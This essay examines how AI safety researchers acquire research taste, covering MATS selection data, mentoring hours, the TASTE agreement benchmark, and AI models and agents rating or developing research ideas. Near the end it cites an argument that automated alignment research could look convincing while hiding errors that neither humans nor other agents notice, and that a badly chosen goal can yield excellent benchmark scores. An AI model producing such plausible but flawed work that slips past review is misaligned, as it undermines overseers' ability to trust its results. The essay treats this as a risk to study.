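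MATS has also begun to test applicants for research taste. For the summer 2026 cohort, 393 applicants completed an exercise in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 63% of the time, an applicant whom mentors ranked for a place outscored one they did not rank, compared with 50% by chance. The main application score predicted the rankings about as well. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so the exercise seems to measure something different, though nobody yet knows whether it predicts good research. It would also need supervision, because the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, almost exactly the same as the top tier of honest applicants.

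Kidd replied in the comments on the audit that MATS mainly wants to get talented people into AI safety careers quickly, and does not aim to be the only reason they get there. Kidd cited an earlier alumni survey in which 78% of respondents thought MATS was "possibly" or "probably" the reason their publication existed. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, has said that it would not exist without MATS. Kidd also opposed another commenter's suggestion to admit people by lottery, because mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and because the most important outcomes take 6 to 18 months to appear.

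Those are decent reasons not to run a lottery, but Thomas-Walters's design does not need one. It uses application scores, which programs already have, and outcome data, much of which is public. Someone who works on the training program ML4Good raised a better objection, saying that a cohort exists mostly for its best three participants. A comparison at the cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job but less so for developing taste, because an exceptional junior researcher might gain the most from a good mentor.

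### Iterators and Connectors

Employers also told MATS, in the 23 interviews of late 2025, that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. MATS reported in its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension that fellows, too, generally felt they had only begun to build momentum after ten weeks.

Because senior staff have so little time to supervise, many organizations hire only people who need little supervision. They rely most on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Some asked for longer trials, while others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. They also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS's existing ratings are closely correlated,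 so such a form might mostly record whether the mentor liked working with the fellow.

MATS uses "Iterators" for researchers who extend an existing agenda by experiment and "Connectors" for those who create new agendas. In winter 2023–24, mentors evaluated 56 fellows and thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but only 16% could found a new AI safety research organization. Founding an organization takes more than taste, so the second number is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that the program was producing many more Iterators than Connectors.

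For now, that is what employers want. But most of the technical organizations interviewed expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more daily experiments. Senior engineers already get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. Answering a question under the report, one of the people behind it said labs were starting to look for "Iterators with extreme research taste". These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has not formally checked how its 2024 predictions turned out. If employers are right, automation will make taste more valuable while removing some of the junior jobs in which people used to acquire it.

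### Learning taste on the job

A program that mostly trains Iterators could still be a good way to produce Connectors, if people pick up strategic taste later. Kidd and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure argued about this in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Habryka wrote that the median MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end about half could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd said that measures of technical ability had consistently improved. Fellows probably did spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than three years earlier, which Kidd considered good. He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka respects seem to think people can learn strategy and taste on the job.

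Habryka agreed that they often can, but he was pessimistic about recruiting people who do not seem to care deeply about existential risk. He also said that many MATS mentors who do good research do not necessarily know what matters most for the field. If he is right, a fellow could spend years with an excellent researcher and learn a lot of tactical taste but not much strategic taste.

Another MATS mentor complained about fellows' incentives, saying that most of the projects at a recent poster session had looked shallow. As an intern in 2017, this mentor had spent three months mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. Fellows now, the mentor said, need something to show employers, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. The mentor had responded by choosing fellows who seemed comfortable producing nothing for a whole program. Kidd said MATS had repeatedly tried strategy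 workshops and reading groups, but few fellows engaged with them.

Mentor ratings were roughly flat from the sixth cohort to the eighth and a little higher in the ninth, which does not clearly support either the steady improvement Kidd described or the decline Habryka saw. The published averages do not follow the same mentors over time, so they cannot rule out Habryka's suspicion that MATS had recruited more mentors who value machine learning skill. Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly, with fewer very impressive people but also fewer very weak ones. Losing some of the strongest people could matter more than having fewer weak ones in a field that depends on a few people to set new directions.

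How much people learn also depends heavily on the job. Nanda's account implies that people learn to choose directions by choosing them and seeing what happens. A junior who joins a large team and spends three years on its leader's agenda may get little more practice at this than a fellow. Someone who has to propose projects, defend them and deal with the results will get much more, but will waste more time on bad ideas.

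### Six hours with a mentor

In a 2024 online exchange, one participant said that most beginners need at least an hour of a mentor's time every other week, and that few researchers could both teach the skill of judging ideas and spare the time. Another replied that plenty of mentors seemed happy to give 30 minutes a week, citing the popularity of programs like MATS.

These are the same amount of time, so the disagreement was about how long the mentoring should continue. MATS mentoring lasts for months and a PhD for years, and the reply to the optimist was that good taste probably often requires those years. At half an hour a week, a twelve-week fellowship provides six hours with a mentor, a four-month one provides about eight and a half, and five years would provide 130.

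Fellows can often get more than six hours. Kidd said in 2025 that MATS had accepted 75% of the previous cohort into a six-month extension, which would bring the total to about 19 hours if meetings continued at the same pace. Some mentors probably keep advising their former fellows after that, but the optimist in the 2024 exchange doubted that MATS had counted how many do.

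## How far experienced researchers agree about good research

A junior researcher who learns from a mentor's ratings, as in Olah's exercise, can learn only what the ratings contain. One way to test the ratings is to show several experienced researchers the same ideas and see whether they prefer the same ones. If they agree about as often as they would by chance, a junior who copies one of them may be learning mostly noise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran this test on AI safety proposals. They had to measure how often people agree before they could build a benchmark for AI models, and at first people barely agreed.

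### Ten raters and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these projects, then wrote new proposals for 45 questions, some of which came from the team. After several rounds of filtering, three proposals remained for each question, 135 in all.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals as if they were mentors choosing projects for the next fellows. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, a typical AI-written idea, to 5, an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also reported their confidence for each set of three proposals.

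The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two people in the other pair. They did not count agreement within a pair, because one partner might have persuaded the other.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

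Only the 68% figure is clearly better than chance. Discussion did not improve the judgments overall, but afterward a researcher's strong confidence was a better sign that others would agree. Perhaps talking to a partner mainly helped people notice which of their opinions they could defend. However, the 68% figure is based on only about sixty comparisons. Roughly half of them came from one researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%.

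Baig and colleagues' final benchmark keeps only confident judgments made after discussion, and requires the rater to have scored the two proposals at least two points apart. It also limits each proposal to ten pairs. That leaves 92 pairs, and on the 85 that the team could test, other researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% depends somewhat on which pairs the team dropped to meet the limit, since random choices gave figures from 70% to 82%.

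Researchers agree 77% of the time when one of them is sure and sees a large difference. A junior researcher with a list of thirty ideas also needs help when the difference is smaller or the judgment less certain.

### From agreement to accuracy

With some strong assumptions, we can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every rater picks it with the same probability q, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 0.53 then gives q ≈ 0.62.

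Being right 62% of the time is better than the raw agreement suggests, because two people who are each right that often still disagree on nearly half of all pairs. Thirty yes-or-no ratings of that quality would contain about as much information as 1.3 finished projects, if each project reliably showed whether its idea was good. A majority vote of five such raters would be right about 72% of the time. Perez gets some of this benefit when he sends a project plan to several people whose judgment he respects, but many fellows have only one mentor to ask.

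The 53% figure comes from 370 comparisons and is statistically close to chance. If the comparisons were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 58%, so q could be anything from 0.5, a coin flip, to about 0.7. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same people and proposals appear in many comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. All ten raters came through MATS or Constellation, an AI safety research center, and people who work in the same places tend to pick up the same fashions. If a fashion leads two raters to prefer the same bad proposal, they agree but are both wrong, so q is lower than the calculation implies.

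Even without assuming that raters err independently, the data limit how accurate they can be on average. When two raters disagree about which proposal is better, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree 47% of the time, their average error rate is at least 23.5%, so their average accuracy is at most 76.5%. The data don't give a comparably useful lower limit, because both raters could be wrong whenever they agree.

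Baig and colleagues tried a simple form of pooling, averaging a confident rater's initial score with their partner's. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging. The test had only 44 comparisons, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that a few more opinions would fix the problem.

The 68% agreement also suggests that these pairs were easier for everybody. Even a perfect rater would agree only 62% of the time with colleagues who are right 62% of the time, so unless the higher figure is due to luck or shared fashion, the colleagues must also have been more accurate on these pairs. If both sides were equally accurate on them, each was right about 80% of the time. A junior might therefore learn more from a mentor who says which five ratings they are sure of than from one who gives thirty scores with no indication of confidence.

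### Ten minutes a proposal

An AI model sorted 129 of the raters' disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one rater had misread the proposal; in 6%, both raters found the text confusing; and in 9%, one rater did not know about relevant earlier work. So nearly a third of these disagreements might disappear if raters read more carefully and knew the literature better.

The schedule allowed an average of six minutes to read and score each proposal alone, and four more to discuss it. One critic argued online that this was too little time for a considered opinion. That seems right, although a mentor who rates thirty ideas in an afternoon does not have much longer for each, but can at least ask the junior what an unclear sentence means.

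Other disagreements were more substantial. In 23% of cases the raters had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One pair argued about a proposal to check whether jailbreaking a model leaves detectable traces. They understood each other but ranked it differently, because one liked it as a simple, foundational step and the other thought it lacked novelty.

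Neither researcher was necessarily wrong, which is a problem for the calculation of q because it depends on there being a single right answer. A junior could learn from either researcher, but only by hearing their reasons, since the scores alone just show that the two disagree.

The proposals were also unusually hard to tell apart. One model wrote all of them, the filters favored those that resembled human proposals, and 72% of the overall scores were 2 or 3. A newcomer's own list probably contains some ideas that any mentor would reject at once. More experienced raters might also do better, especially in their own specialties. Both points suggest that 53% understates how useful a good mentor's ratings are, but nobody knows by how much.

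The most serious limitation of *TASTE* is that nobody carried out the projects. It measures whether researchers like the same proposals, and they might all like the wrong ones. Testing thirty of the proposals properly, with two fellows on each for four months, would take sixty fellows. A fellowship program could learn something with less effort by recording several mentors' ratings of proposals before each cohort starts and comparing them with how the projects turn out, although it would learn nothing about the projects it turned down.

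In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of Anthropic's selection of projects for its next fellows. The people choosing weren't told that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The team had picked the two from forty, so the 37th place reflects human selection as well as the model's ideas.

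### Could an AI model rate the ideas?

AI models could save mentors with many juniors a lot of time if they rated ideas well, but they are not yet good enough at choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels 60% of the time, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

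Part of the problem is that models give too much weight to whether a proposal answers the question it was written for, even when instructed not to. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it chose correctly on 69% of pairs written for different questions but only 31% of pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised the 31% to 47%. There were only 18 same-question pairs, so these numbers are rough.

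Another critic objected that the comparison with humans was unfair because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not. Human agreement was clearly above chance only after discussion. One of the benchmark's developers conceded that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The developer still preferred giving models more time to reason over scripting a discussion for them. More reasoning did raise Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%.

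The critic is right about the wording, but the 60% and 53% figures aren't directly comparable. The 53% includes all the close calls, while the models were tested only on pairs that a confident researcher had found easy to separate. Other researchers reached 77% on those pairs, so the figures don't show that Fable 5 is already a better judge than a researcher working alone.

Models do much better at tactical taste. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) fixed the research problem and had models choose the experiments and interpret the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Sherburn measured taste by how much computing power a researcher needs to reach a given score, so one who matches an expert's score with half as much has twice the taste. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A junior researcher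 could now reasonably ask a model for a second opinion on the next experiment.

Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, the study measures how well models anticipate researchers' choices, which is different from making good ones. A model can match a field's directions by following its fashions, and those directions may be unhelpful.

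### Agents against 28 researchers

The AI agents that reduced ten measurable alignment failures also found better methods than experienced researchers did for all seven of the failures on which they were compared. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

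Each method's score was the geometric mean of its progress on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if at least one benchmark did not improve. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero.

But the humans had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents also tried about 150 methods per failure, against roughly four human ideas. If agents and humans were equally good at coming up with ideas, the best of the 154 would still be an agent's 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

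A second experiment gives better evidence about the value of an experienced researcher's idea. Chen's team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups ended up with similar scores. Each method took only about half an hour to train, so agents that began with a poor idea could soon abandon it. This result favors Perez's approach because it suggests that the first choice of method matters much less when feedback is fast and takes little compute.

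The agents' scores are weak evidence about strategic taste, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. If they had picked ten trivial failures, the agents could have scored just as well. The score shows how much a method reduced deception on those tests, but someone still has to decide whether deception matters more than some other problem, and whether the tests capture the dangerous kind. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) writes that people still have to decide "which metrics are worth maximizing and why".

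Letting a model make that decision is risky because its mistakes may be hard to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. A badly chosen goal may produce excellent benchmark scores for years, whereas a bad training method produces a bad score within the hour.

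Developers could train models to choose goals by using researchers' preferences as labels, and *TASTE* offers a way to collect better labels. But a model trained this way would learn the raters' shared fashions along with their good judgment. If thousands of junior researchers then learned from the same model, they would all pick up the same mistakes.
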